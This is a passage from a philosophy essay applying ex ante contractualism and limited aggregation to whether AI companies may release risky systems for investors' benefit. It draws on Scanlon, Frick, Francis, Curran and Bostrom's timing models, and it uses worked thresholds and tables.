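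Frick's formula gives $50 because it compares the two options without regard to where she started. The $40 she never made counts the same as the $10 of savings she loses, though many people would treat them differently. Losing savings can upset plans she has already made, such as when to retire, while missing a windfall does not. In a note to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James suggests a way for contractualists to mark the difference. Scanlon's comparison of burdens always includes the benefits a person would forgo, but James would include them only in contexts where people have generic reasons to claim them. People plainly have such reasons to want a secure old age, but it is harder to find one for wanting the extra profit from this particular release.

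Measuring the investor's loss against what she could rightly expect is circular. She can rightly expect the profit only if the company may release the system, which is what the comparison is supposed to settle. The $50 figure avoids this circularity and is also the most generous to her. If an exposed person's complaint outweighs a loss of $50, it also outweighs a loss of $10.

An investor must discount her profits by the chance that she never receives them, just as the exposed person discounts her death by the chance that it never happens. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes some ordinary ways shareholders in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could lose money. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and must pay some of that regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Suppose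 a release has a one in four chance of earning an investor $20,000 and otherwise earns her nothing. Cancelling it costs her $5,000 in expectation. If the company instead postpones it by a year, and she could earn 7 per cent a year elsewhere, the delay costs her about $330, provided no rival takes the market in the meantime.

When shares trade on an exchange, buyers and sellers have already done this discounting. If the price falls by $50 on the day the company announces a delay, that fall is roughly the market's estimate of the expected loss, and discounting it again would understate the complaint.

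### What investors chose and what companies told them

Investors also took on their risk voluntarily. James uses voluntariness to distinguish two of Scanlon's cases. Workers who build transmission towers may accept the dangers of the job, whereas we either don't suppose that Jones accepted the risk of getting trapped in the transmitter room or suppose that he had no adequate alternative employment. Someone who picks an AI company's stock is like the builders. Endörfer attributes to Scanlon the related view that a person's choice to face a risk typically affects what others owe her only insofar as the choice could have made the harm more likely. Buying shares meets this condition, since people who buy none lose nothing when the price falls.

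A choice counts for less if the person did not know what she was choosing, so it matters what companies told their investors. Before it reorganised in 2025, OpenAI was unusually blunt. It warned investors in its for-profit arm that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, that they might see no return, and that they would be wise to view the investment in the spirit of a donation. Anyone who read that and invested anyway had little reason to be surprised if caution later cost them money.

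OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO, so outsiders could not read its warnings to new shareholders at that stage.

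Anthropic's early backers could have known about its public purpose. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a 2021 certificate that commits the company to developing AI responsibly for the improvement of humanity, and later versions that refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Buyers of its public shares could read the same commitment on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. The company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit. This is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's old promise that its mission would take precedence, because it leaves open which interest has priority.

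Investors also had reasons to doubt that safety would prevail. Anthropic has given an independent trust the power to choose most of its directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Investors also had the example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

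A reasonable investor could therefore expect that safety might sometimes cost her money, though not that it always would. The share price may already reflect this. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Anyone who paid less for that reason has already received some compensation for the risk of a delay.

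Anthropic's general warnings to investors were prominent. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its stock carries "a high degree of risk", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes its unusual warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote so much for investors and so little about the risks to everyone else. A contractualist would care more that investors could read the warning and decide not to invest, whereas people exposed to the catastrophic risk remain exposed even if they read it.

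These documents are evidence only about the investors' complaint. If a company had promised its shareholders that profit would always come first, a delay would give them a stronger complaint against it, and perhaps a claim to compensation. But it is hard to see how that promise could oblige a stranger to accept more danger.

### When the exposed person's complaint is stronger

Let *D* be what an exposed person would lose by dying, *L* what an investor can expect to lose through delay, and *p* the probability that release kills the exposed person. Assume for now that the exposed person gains nothing from the system and that the investor is out of danger. Then:

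- the exposed person's complaint against release is *p* × *D*
- the investor's complaint against delay is *L*

The exposed person's complaint is stronger when *p* × *D* is greater than *L*, which is the same as saying:

*p* > *L*/*D*

The ratio makes sense only if both losses are measured in the same unit, and dollars are a poor choice. Suppose a founder would lose $9 billion through delay. At $10 million per life, the founder's complaint would be 900 times as strong as a complaint from someone certain to die, and release would be permissible even if it killed that person. The $10 million figure comes from the sums that people with ordinary incomes will give up for small reductions in their risk of death. It does not imply that anyone who loses more than $10 million has suffered something worse than death. An extra $1,000 does much less for a rich person's life than for a poor person's, so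 a dollar scale inflates the complaints of those who need the money least.

Contractualists care about what a loss does to someone's life, so time is a better unit. If the exposed person could expect forty more good years, losing 1 per cent of them would mean losing about five months. The table compares three investors, whose losses from delay are 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.001 per cent as bad as the exposed person's death.

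| Investor's loss as a share of *D* | Equivalent loss of good life | Risk above which the exposed person's complaint is stronger | Stronger complaint if the risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About five months | 1 in 100 | Investor's |
| 0.1% | About two weeks | 1 in 1,000 | Investor's |
| 0.001% | About three and a half hours | 1 in 100,000 | Exposed person's |

A person exposed to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death loses 35 hours of good life in expectation. That is more than the three and a half hours in the bottom row but much less than the two weeks in the middle row.

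We can also estimate *L* without putting a price on anything, by asking what risk of death someone in the investor's position could sensibly run to avoid the same loss. If she could sensibly accept a risk of at most one in 1,000, her loss is 0.1 per cent as bad for her as her own death. If the exposed person has as much life ahead of her as the investor does, the threshold is also one in 1,000. The rule therefore lets a company expose a stranger, for an investor's sake, to about the risk that the investor could sensibly accept for the same money. This gives the rule some appeal, although accepting a danger for oneself is not the same as imposing it on someone else.

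Ex ante contractualism therefore gives the public no absolute priority over investors. If the risk is one in a million, the exposed person's complaint is worth 21 minutes of good life, and an investor whose loss is as bad as losing a single day has a much stronger one. People drive across town to save money on groceries, which slightly endangers them and everyone they pass. If money could never compete with lives, however small the danger, these trips would be forbidden and Ashford's objection about flying would return. Ex ante contractualists discount complaints for probability to avoid that result, so they must also do so when the beneficiaries are shareholders.

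### Founders, funds and pension savers

A venture capital fund may have the largest loss on paper, but it has no complaint because it has no life that could go worse. The people who share its losses do have complaints, including the partners who manage it and, when universities or pension schemes have invested, students, staff and pensioners. A fund's loss of $1 billion may consist of a few large losses for wealthy partners and many small losses for other people, and each person can object only to her own share.

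A founder whose fortune falls from $10 billion to $1 billion will hardly live any differently. Suppose the change is as bad as losing one good day. One day is about 1/14,600 of forty years, so the founder's complaint is weaker than the exposed person's if that person's risk of death is greater than 1 in 14,600. A founder who plans to give most of the money away loses even less. ABC News reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. If their fortunes fell, the recipients of those gifts would then bear most of the loss. A patient whose treatment the money would have paid for could have a strong complaint, but it would be the patient's, not the founder's.

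Founders may have a better complaint than lost money, because someone who has spent years building a system has a personal reason to want it finished and used. But a year's wait interrupts that work without destroying it, so this complaint would be much stronger against a permanent ban than against another round of tests.

In November Anthropic (2026) priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, and many pension savers will come to hold some through funds whose stocks they did not pick individually. Suppose a woman has a pension of $200,000, with 1 per cent of it in an AI company whose shares fall by 30 per cent when it announces a delay. She loses $600. For someone of ordinary means, $10 million per life is a tolerable guide to small sums, which makes her loss 0.006 per cent as bad as dying. Her complaint therefore outweighs that of a person exposed to the risk only if that person's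 risk of death is below about 1 in 17,000.

If her whole pension were in the company, she would lose $60,000. Suppose she then had to work two years longer, and each of those years was a tenth worse than a year of retirement. Her loss would equal a fifth of a year of good life, or 0.5 per cent of the exposed person's forty years, so the threshold would rise to 1 in 200. Her complaint would be about seventy times as strong as the founder's, even though she would lose far less money.

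How she came to be so exposed matters. If she bought the shares herself after reading the warnings, she chose the risk and could have spread it. If her employer put all her savings in the shares through its scheme without asking her, she is closer to Jones, who had not volunteered for the danger he was in.

Her case creates a difficulty for a theory that compares only the strongest complaint on each side. A single saver facing ruin could set the threshold for everyone, and the company's richest shareholders could benefit from the strength of her complaint. But the company could delay the release and repay her $60,000, perhaps at its wealthier shareholders' expense. She would then have no complaint left, because money can fully replace a lost pension, though it cannot compensate someone who has died. If this arrangement is affordable, the company should compare the exposed person's danger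 with the losses of investors who can bear them.

### Profit from other people's danger

The threshold does not depend on why the company imposes a risk. An ambulance service and an AI company might each expose a pedestrian to one chance in 100,000 of death, the first to treat a patient's sprained wrist and the second to raise an investor's returns. If the wrist and the returns mattered equally to the people concerned, the formula would treat the two risks alike. Many people would object more strongly to the second, and contractualism can accommodate their objection. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who thinks people can reject a principle because of "the significance of a certain type of conduct being permitted", apart from its consequences. An exposed person might object to living under a principle that lets others gamble with her life for profit, even if the risk is small and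 she survives it.

One could add this objection to her side as a fixed amount, *E*, so that her complaint would be stronger whenever *p* × *D* + *E* was greater than *L*. But *E* would not shrink as the danger did, so if *E* were greater than *L*, her complaint would be stronger however small the risk. This would rule out too much, since a pizza company's drivers endanger pedestrians for profit every evening, and few pedestrians feel wronged as long as the drivers are careful.

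The objection more plausibly grows with the danger. If a risk that someone imposes on a stranger for profit counted ten times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to a tenth of *L*/*D*. For the investor who would lose the equivalent of two weeks, it would drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But contractualism gives no basis for choosing ten, and someone who wanted to permit the release could just as easily propose two.

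The comparison with pizza drivers suggests that people object more to carelessness and one-sided danger than to profit. Kumar would permit air travel only under standards of due care. James thinks that even when workers accept a dangerous job, employers can owe them steady safety improvements when these are reasonably affordable.

The same arithmetic can show when a company must take an extra precaution. Suppose another month of testing would cut the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the worst-placed investor would lose the equivalent of three and a half hours of good life by waiting. The tests are worth nearly 32 hours to each exposed person. Her complaint against skipping them is about nine times as strong as the investor's complaint against waiting, so the company must run them, even if the original risk was small enough to permit release if there were no safer option.

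Scanlon and James would both go further than this when some people bear a risk for other people's benefit. Scanlon's 1998 standard of care does not vary with the size of the benefit, but *L*/*D* does. If investors came to expect ten times as much from a release, measured by its effect on their lives, the company could impose ten times the risk under the formula, which Scanlon would not allow. James's standard is stricter still. It requires reasonably available precautions that leave each person who bears a risk with a favourable ratio of expected benefits, and an exposed person who gains nothing has an unfavourable ratio at any level of risk. Investors' losses could help to settle which precautions are reasonably available, but could not make up for her lack of benefit.

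The two kinds of standard can work together. A company could be required first to meet a level of care that does not fall as its prospects improve, and only then to use *L*/*D* to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough. This would permit ordinary driving and pizza delivery, but a company could not argue that a very profitable system needs less testing. Some people could still be made to bear a small risk purely for an investor's sake, which James's standard seems to rule out.

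### Investors who would die too

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, an investor has to subtract her own risk of death from her return, as in the earlier example of a one-in-15,000 risk. When she has as much life left as the exposed person, her complaint against delay is *L* − *p* × *D*. The exposed person's complaint is then stronger when *p* is greater than *L*/(2*D*), half the previous threshold.

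For an investor who would lose the equivalent of two weeks, or 0.1 per cent of *D*, the results are as follows:

- If the risk is below 1 in 2,000, the investor has the stronger complaint.
- If it is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, she still does better with release, but the exposed person's complaint is stronger.
- If it is above 1 in 1,000, she would be better off waiting too.

An older investor has less life to lose, so less is subtracted from her complaint. If she could expect only ten more good years, the exposed person's complaint would become the stronger one at a risk of death of 1 in 1,250 instead of 1 in 2,000. An exposed child with eighty years ahead of her has twice as much to lose as someone with forty, which halves the threshold if the investor is out of danger.

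The middle range is a reply to a common defence of risky projects, that the people running them would hardly go ahead if they expected to die. A founder's willingness to share the danger shows, at most, that the gamble is worthwhile for someone who stands to profit from it. Even if the founder has judged the odds correctly, the risk may be up to twice what an exposed person without shares has to accept.

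Some shareholders would also be better off if the company waited. The saver with $600 at stake is herself exposed to the danger, and a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would be worse for her in expectation than losing the $600.

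## Whether the numbers of investors, exposed people and future people count

The threshold *L*/*D* compares one investor with one exposed person, so it stays the same however many people there are on each side. Neither the investors' losses nor the public's risks can be added together. If a release gave one stranger a 1 per cent risk of death, her complaint would be as strong as each person's would be if it gave all eight billion of us that risk. The expected number of deaths would be 0.01 in the first case and 80 million in the second.

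Suppose releasing a system has a 1-in-4,000 chance of killing everyone, and delay would deprive one investor of the equivalent of two weeks of good life, which is 0.1 per cent as bad for her as dying. Release would also endanger her, and subtracting that risk leaves her with a complaint against delay worth 0.075 per cent of a life. An exposed person who gains nothing from the system has a complaint against release worth 0.025 per cent. The investor's complaint is three times as strong, so a contractualist who compares only the strongest complaints would permit release. They would permit it even if she were the company's only investor, although the expected number of deaths is two million.

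Contractualists who find this unacceptable need a way of counting the public that does not also let the company add up its investors' losses.

### Adding up claims that are close in strength

Many philosophers who agree with Scanlon about the transmitter room still want numbers to count when the stakes on both sides are serious. They usually adopt limited aggregation, which Mann (2026) calls the Relevance View. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, aims to explain why we should save a large number of people from becoming permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, even though no number of very minor harms outweighs a death.

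Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out Voorhoeve's principle step by step:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
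5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims.

For Voorhoeve, a claim is relevant to a stronger competing claim only if the person who holds it may put it first. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, gives the example of Xavier, who is dying, and Yolanda, who has a headache. If Yolanda had to choose between curing her headache and saving Xavier, she would have to save him, so she cannot insist that somebody else cure her headache while he dies. The same is true of everyone else with a headache, so their claims are not added together against Xavier's. But Yolanda would not have to give up her legs to save Xavier, so the claims of people who would otherwise lose their legs can be added together, and enough of them can outweigh his.

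An investor's $1,000 would be as irrelevant to a stranger's certain death as Yolanda's headache is to Xavier's death, but a loss that ruined the investor might count.

### Relevance before and after discounting

Limited aggregationists have to discount harms by their probability at some stage, or their view would imply that ordinary driving is wrong. Their verdict can depend on whether they discount before or after deciding which claims are relevant.

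Suppose a million investors would each lose $1,000 if release were delayed, while release would endanger people in a region where none of the investors live, and those people would gain nothing from it. Suppose also that a life is worth $10 million, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. The one-tenth threshold is only illustrative.

If a death counts as a $10 million harm and each person in the region faces a 1-in-2,000 risk of death, each person's expected burden is $5,000. If the company judges relevance by the undiscounted harm, it compares an investor's $1,000 with $10 million, so the investors' claims are irrelevant and the company must wait. If it first discounts the harm by its probability, it compares $1,000 with $5,000. An investor's claim is then a fifth as strong as an exposed person's, so the investors' claims count, and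 the right choice depends on how many people are on each side.

| Risk to each person | People exposed | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint only | Relevance by undiscounted harm | Relevance by discounted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | Delay | Delay | Release |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100 million | 50,000 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100 million | 5,000 | Release | Delay | Delay |
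| 1 in 200,000 | 100 million | 500 | Release | Delay | Release |

The third row shows how limited aggregation can help the public. One investor's $1,000 outweighs one exposed person's $500, but the two claims are close enough in size to be added up, and the public's claims total $50 billion against the investors' $1 billion. The first row shows the danger for a small town, whose residents lose if there are enough investors.

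Judging relevance by the undiscounted harm avoids that result but forbids too much. Curran imagines a new flight path that would save a great many passengers time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk from falling aircraft. If convenience is irrelevant when weighed against death, however unlikely, the airline may never use the route. Discounting first avoids this, but it reduces each person's burden in the last row of the table to $50, a twentieth of an investor's loss, so the claims of 100 million people are excluded and 500 expected deaths are ignored.

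Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, shows that ex post versions also have difficulties, using the example of a trapped miner called Anne. Rescuers can either almost certainly save her or cure a vast number of sore throats. Suppose they judge relevance separately for each possible outcome. If Anne is alive, the sore throats are irrelevant. If she has already died, the sore throats have no competing claim, so they count. With enough of them, their total outweighs Anne's claim even after it is discounted for the low probability that she is dead. The slightest doubt about whether she is alive can therefore favour curing the sore throats over trying to save her.

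The same method would let an AI company release a system that would almost certainly kill someone. Suppose a release has a 99 per cent chance of killing one person and is otherwise harmless. If no one dies, nothing competes with a million investors' claims to $1,000 each. Discounted to 1 per cent of their full strength, because that outcome has a 1 per cent chance, those claims total $10 million, which is more than the likely victim's claim of $9.9 million.

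The rescuers could instead compare claims across all the possibilities before discounting. But then even a tiny chance that Anne was alive would stop them from relieving any number of people's chronic pain. Discounting first avoids this result but does worse in another case, where at most one of 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive and there is an even chance that nobody is. Each passenger's claim is discounted to 1/20,000 of its strength, so small benefits to other people can outweigh a 50 per cent chance of saving a life. They could not outweigh that chance if the rescuers knew which passenger might be alive. Steuwer thinks these failures strengthen the case for the ex ante version.

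Repeated choices cause trouble for that version too. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that two plausible beliefs conflict: that it is wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save a life, and that it is acceptable to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure her headache. If we take that risk often enough, somebody will probably die. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no form of limited aggregation can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that Horton's argument works equally well without risk, because it relies on principles about how to make a series of choices, and rejects those principles. If Wu is right, limited aggregationists have to explain how one choice bears on the next, but Horton has not found a problem specific to risk.

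### Keeping small risks of death in the count

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, tries to solve the problem in the table's last row. In the main example, eight million New Yorkers each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and we can either remove that risk or save 100 Texans from certain death. Removing the risk saves 800 lives on average.

Francis begins with a different choice, between saving one known person and saving 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from the eight million. We should surely save the 800, so each New Yorker's small risk must be relevant to the known person's certain death. Limited aggregationists think relevance depends on how one individual's claim compares with another's, so the relevance of a New Yorker's claim cannot depend on what happens to her neighbours. Her claim must therefore stay relevant when the risk is that all eight million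 die together. Frick's formula conflicts with the first step, but Frick would probably accept that step, since he thinks enough expected deaths outweigh one known person's claim.

Francis therefore gives up the idea that a claim has a single strength. Whether a claim stays relevant depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, but its power to exclude other claims and its weight in the total depend on her expected loss. In the last row of the table, each exposed person's $50 burden now counts because she might die. The public's claims total $5 billion against the investors' $1 billion, so the company must wait.

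But a small risk of death does little to exclude other people's small losses from consideration, so the investors' claims count as well. In the first row, Francis's rule would still let the company endanger the town. When every individual risk is small, the rule comes close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Francis accepts a result of this kind, that sparing a large enough population a migraine can matter more than saving one Californian who will be selected by chance. To make this easier to believe, Francis estimates very roughly that making in-flight entertainment systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year through air pollution, yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers must stop. That is a fair point about everyday production, but it does little to help anyone who turned to contractualism to avoid adding up shareholders' small losses.

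### Future people's complaints

*Longtermists* think we should often prioritize improving the prospects of people in the very far future. Two of them, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, so even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to an enormous expected benefit. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) points out that this argument assumes we can add welfare across individuals.

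Curran drops that assumption and supposes that future people have complaints just as present people do. Each complaint is still very weak, because hardly anything we do now makes much difference to the prospects of a particular person in the far future. For all-or-nothing catastrophes, the ex post view discounts those complaints just as heavily. Both views therefore favour people whom we can reliably help today, though there are exceptions, such as leaving money in trust. Curran also considers speeding up human progress by five years, which might be a surer way to help but would improve each future life only slightly.

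Limited aggregation would change the verdict only if a small risk of death were relevant to a near-certain one, and Curran denies that it is. Suppose Harry must cross a dangerous road to help a choking child, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him. If relevance depends on what people may refuse to give up, his small risk is irrelevant to her large one. But the same reasoning would stop us from saving Francis's 800 lottery victims instead of one known person, which makes the test a doubtful guide when many people face such risks. Curran suggests that perhaps no theory can both limit aggregation and give catastrophic risks the weight they deserve, and does not insist that longtermism is the view to reject.

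Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* defends a similar conclusion from ex ante contractualism. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. The argument has three steps:

1. Contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones.
2. They should treat large and tiny risks of the same harm in the same way. If Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, we should probably protect Amy, although protecting the others would save four times as many lives on average.
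3. Bednets reduce some people's risk of death by far more than efforts to prevent human extinction reduce anyone's.

The third step is easiest to accept for people who do not exist yet. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even if we knew who someone's parents would be, the odds against that particular child being conceived would be around 700 quadrillion to one.

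For people alive today, Rethink Priorities concedes that AI could be an exception if the risk were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough. The conclusion therefore depends on estimates of the risk and its reduction, as well as on contractualism. Suppose bednets save one recipient in 1,000. A project that cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 500 would give each living person a stronger claim than any recipient has. If it cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, each person's claim would be a tenth as strong as a recipient's.

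### From helping people to endangering them

Both arguments concern a donor with limited money, who cannot help one group without leaving another unaided. An AI company is usually weighing the public's risk against investors' money, not a patient's life. It also controls all of the danger it would add, whereas a donor can usually remove only a small part of an existing danger. If a release adds a 1-in-1,000 risk and a grant for safety research would remove a 1-in-1,000,000 risk, an exposed person's complaint against the company is 1,000 times as strong as her claim on the donor.

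Who creates the danger also matters. Rethink Priorities grants that causing people tiny harms seems harder to justify than failing to prevent them. Harry must run a small risk to save a child, but that does not mean someone else may push him into the road, especially to earn $1,000.

Voorhoeve's test can reflect this difference, although he and Lazar apply it to rescues. Even if an investor does not have to spend $1,000 to protect a stranger from a natural 1-in-2,000 risk of death, she plausibly has to forgo $1,000 that she could earn only by imposing that risk. If so, the investors' claims are irrelevant in the first row of the table even though each is a fifth as strong as a resident's, and the company is not permitted to endanger the town. The principle needs some limit, because people do not have to give up ordering pizza to spare every pedestrian the risk from the delivery driver.

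Future people gain less from this distinction. If a release ruined the world, the people living in it later could object. (If the release had also changed who was born, they would owe it their existence. Curran sets aside this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem.) If the release ended humanity, no future person would exist to object. A company could try to justify itself to "future people, whoever they turn out to be" instead of to particular individuals. Rethink Priorities rejects this approach because most people do not care about justifying themselves to the far future. This objection is weak for the next few generations, since many people do care what their grandchildren will think of them. But the description "future people" helps only if someone will fit it, and after extinction no one will. A company could therefore, strangely, owe future people more if it damaged their world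 than if it prevented them all from being born.

### Ways to give numbers more weight

Under Scanlon's rule for equal complaints, a company deciding whether to run a dangerous test near a town of 1,000 people or a city of a million should choose the town if each resident would face the same risk. But an investor's complaint about lost returns will rarely be exactly as strong as an exposed person's complaint about the risk.

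Rethink Priorities extends the rule to unequal harms. Suppose we can save either Nora from death or other people from permanent paraplegia. If there is only one other person, we should save Nora. If a second joins, deciding as before would ignore that second person, so we should move some way towards saving the group, perhaps by holding a lottery weighted in Nora's favour. As more people join, we eventually have to save the group. The same reasoning would apply if the others faced only papercuts, so Rethink Priorities has to exclude papercuts as irrelevant. The extension therefore needs a relevance test, which brings back the difficulties about discounting, and investors' losses would add up whenever they passed that test.

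Contractualists can instead follow Frick and let other moral reasons count alongside complaints. Francis, drawing on Lazar, objects that if we add up everyone's well-being, enough headaches will outweigh a death, so the extra principle would have to count the number of deaths without letting headaches outweigh them. Francis thinks such a principle would already settle cases of risk, making complaints redundant. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because complaints could still favour saving the trapped miner over preventing two expected deaths, even if the other principle decided the case when there were twenty.

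Impersonal reasons can also be based on the future lives that extinction would prevent, while individual complaints cannot. But appealing to impersonal reasons changes the nature of the objection to release, because the vast number of deaths would make the release worse without giving any victim a stronger complaint. The company would therefore not owe it to any victim to take that number into account.

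A third approach is to reconsider what each person would lose. Someone who dies along with everyone else also loses her family, her community and the human future that gave much of her work its point. These losses affect her own life, so she can cite them as personal reasons. A 1 per cent risk to everyone can therefore give her a stronger complaint than a 1 per cent risk to her alone. By contrast, Curran sets aside self-interested reasons for preventing catastrophes, and Rethink Priorities treats death from an asteroid as roughly as bad for the victim as death from malaria.

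If these further losses are together as bad for her as her own death, her complaint doubles, and so does the danger that an investor has to subtract from the return. In the example of the 1-in-4,000 risk, the two complaints are then equal, and Scanlon's rule for ties would favor the public because of its numbers. If the further losses are any worse, the company must wait even without the rule.

This approach stays closest to contractualism, but it requires contractualists to say that the end of humanity is bad for a person who does not live to see it. Family losses also do not distinguish a shared catastrophe from independent risks, which threaten a person's children too and may leave her alive to grieve. A person's losses beyond her own death hardly grow with the number of strangers who die. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths, but an exposed person's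 complaint would outweigh the same investor's only if these further losses were about 500 times as bad for her as her own death.

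## Whether exposed people gain enough, and what consent and compensation add

Most of the calculations so far assume that an exposed person gets nothing from the system that endangers her. A company may reply that she could gain more than any investor, because advanced AI might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill her. Release could then improve her prospects even though it might also kill her, and she would have no complaint against it.

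*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) develops this reply in the most detail. Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be best for people alive today. He compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive today will die within decades.

Bostrom looks mainly at the life expectancy of the world's population as a whole, so his argument is not contractualist. But a contractualist can apply his figures to one person at a time. Bostrom recommends no policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving development into military or covert programmes.

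### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives people 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

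(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if *x* is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, *x* would have to be less than 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

These figures treat 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. In later models he therefore gives each extra year less weight the more years a person already has. Applying the same adjustment to the simple model lowers the thresholds only to about 93 and 26 per cent.

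It matters more whether a particular release would bring such benefits at all. Suppose a safe release had one chance in 100 of giving everyone 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing. The threshold would then be about 25 per cent, and with one chance in 1,000 it would be about 3 per cent. If the system only improved each person's life by the equivalent of one extra week, the threshold would be about 1 in 2,100. The thresholds for a cure for ageing therefore do not apply to a company selling a better office assistant.

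### People with more and less to lose

The table applies the same calculation to three people with different life expectancies.

| Person | Years left without the system | Highest worthwhile risk if success adds 20 years | Highest worthwhile risk if success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 80 | 20% | 94% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 97% |
| Gravely ill person | 5 | 80% | 99.6% |

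Suppose success adds 20 years. If the risk is below 20 per cent, all three have better prospects with release than if the company never releases the system, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours release. Between 20 and 80 per cent, release is good for the ill person but bad for the child. At a risk of 25 per cent, for example, the child can expect 75 years instead of 80, while the ill person can expect almost 19 instead of 5. Her complaint against never releasing the system is then stronger than the child's complaint against release. The child's complaint is stronger if the risk exceeds 32 per cent.

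Bostrom recognises conflicts of this kind. Other things equal, he says, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. For 20 extra years of life, a poor person whose life would become twice as good could accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, whereas someone whose life would get no better could accept only up to 33 per cent. The choice of when to release a system is therefore competitive ex ante, even if everyone would prefer some release to none.

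Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would share in the benefits. This matters for a company whose investors own the profits. The company can appeal to a poor person's prospects only if she is likely to receive the treatments, which may depend on their price and on whether her country has working hospitals.

Bostrom does consider whether older people's extra years should count for less. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. This would strengthen the child's complaint, because an early catastrophe could deprive her of a normal lifespan that older people have already had. Bostrom rejects the view because extra years might be very valuable to someone if medicine had restored their youth and health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at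 most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Launching now or a year later

A company that has finished a system can usually delay its release to test it for longer, so it need not choose between releasing it now and never releasing it. Bostrom's more detailed models include the option of delay. He expects safety research to advance quickly once researchers can study the finished system, and he often finds that a pause of several months or a few years would then be best. A company at that stage would misuse his paper if it quoted the 97 per cent figure to justify immediate release.

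In rough terms, whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much it cuts the shared risk and how much life a successful launch would add. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of a population of 8.2 billion. If success would bring centuries of life, anyone who dies during the delay loses nearly as much as she would in a catastrophe. Waiting a year therefore favours the average person if it cuts the risk by clearly more than 0.76 percentage points, for example from 5 to 4 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, people who died waiting would lose much less, and a cut of about a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

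Bostrom's assumptions make waiting look worse. He turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, more than three times the present rate of 0.76 per cent. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 20 per cent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula then gives a best delay of about eight months at his death rate and about eleven years at the present one. Eleven years is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. But anyone deciding whether to wait one more year should use the current death rate.

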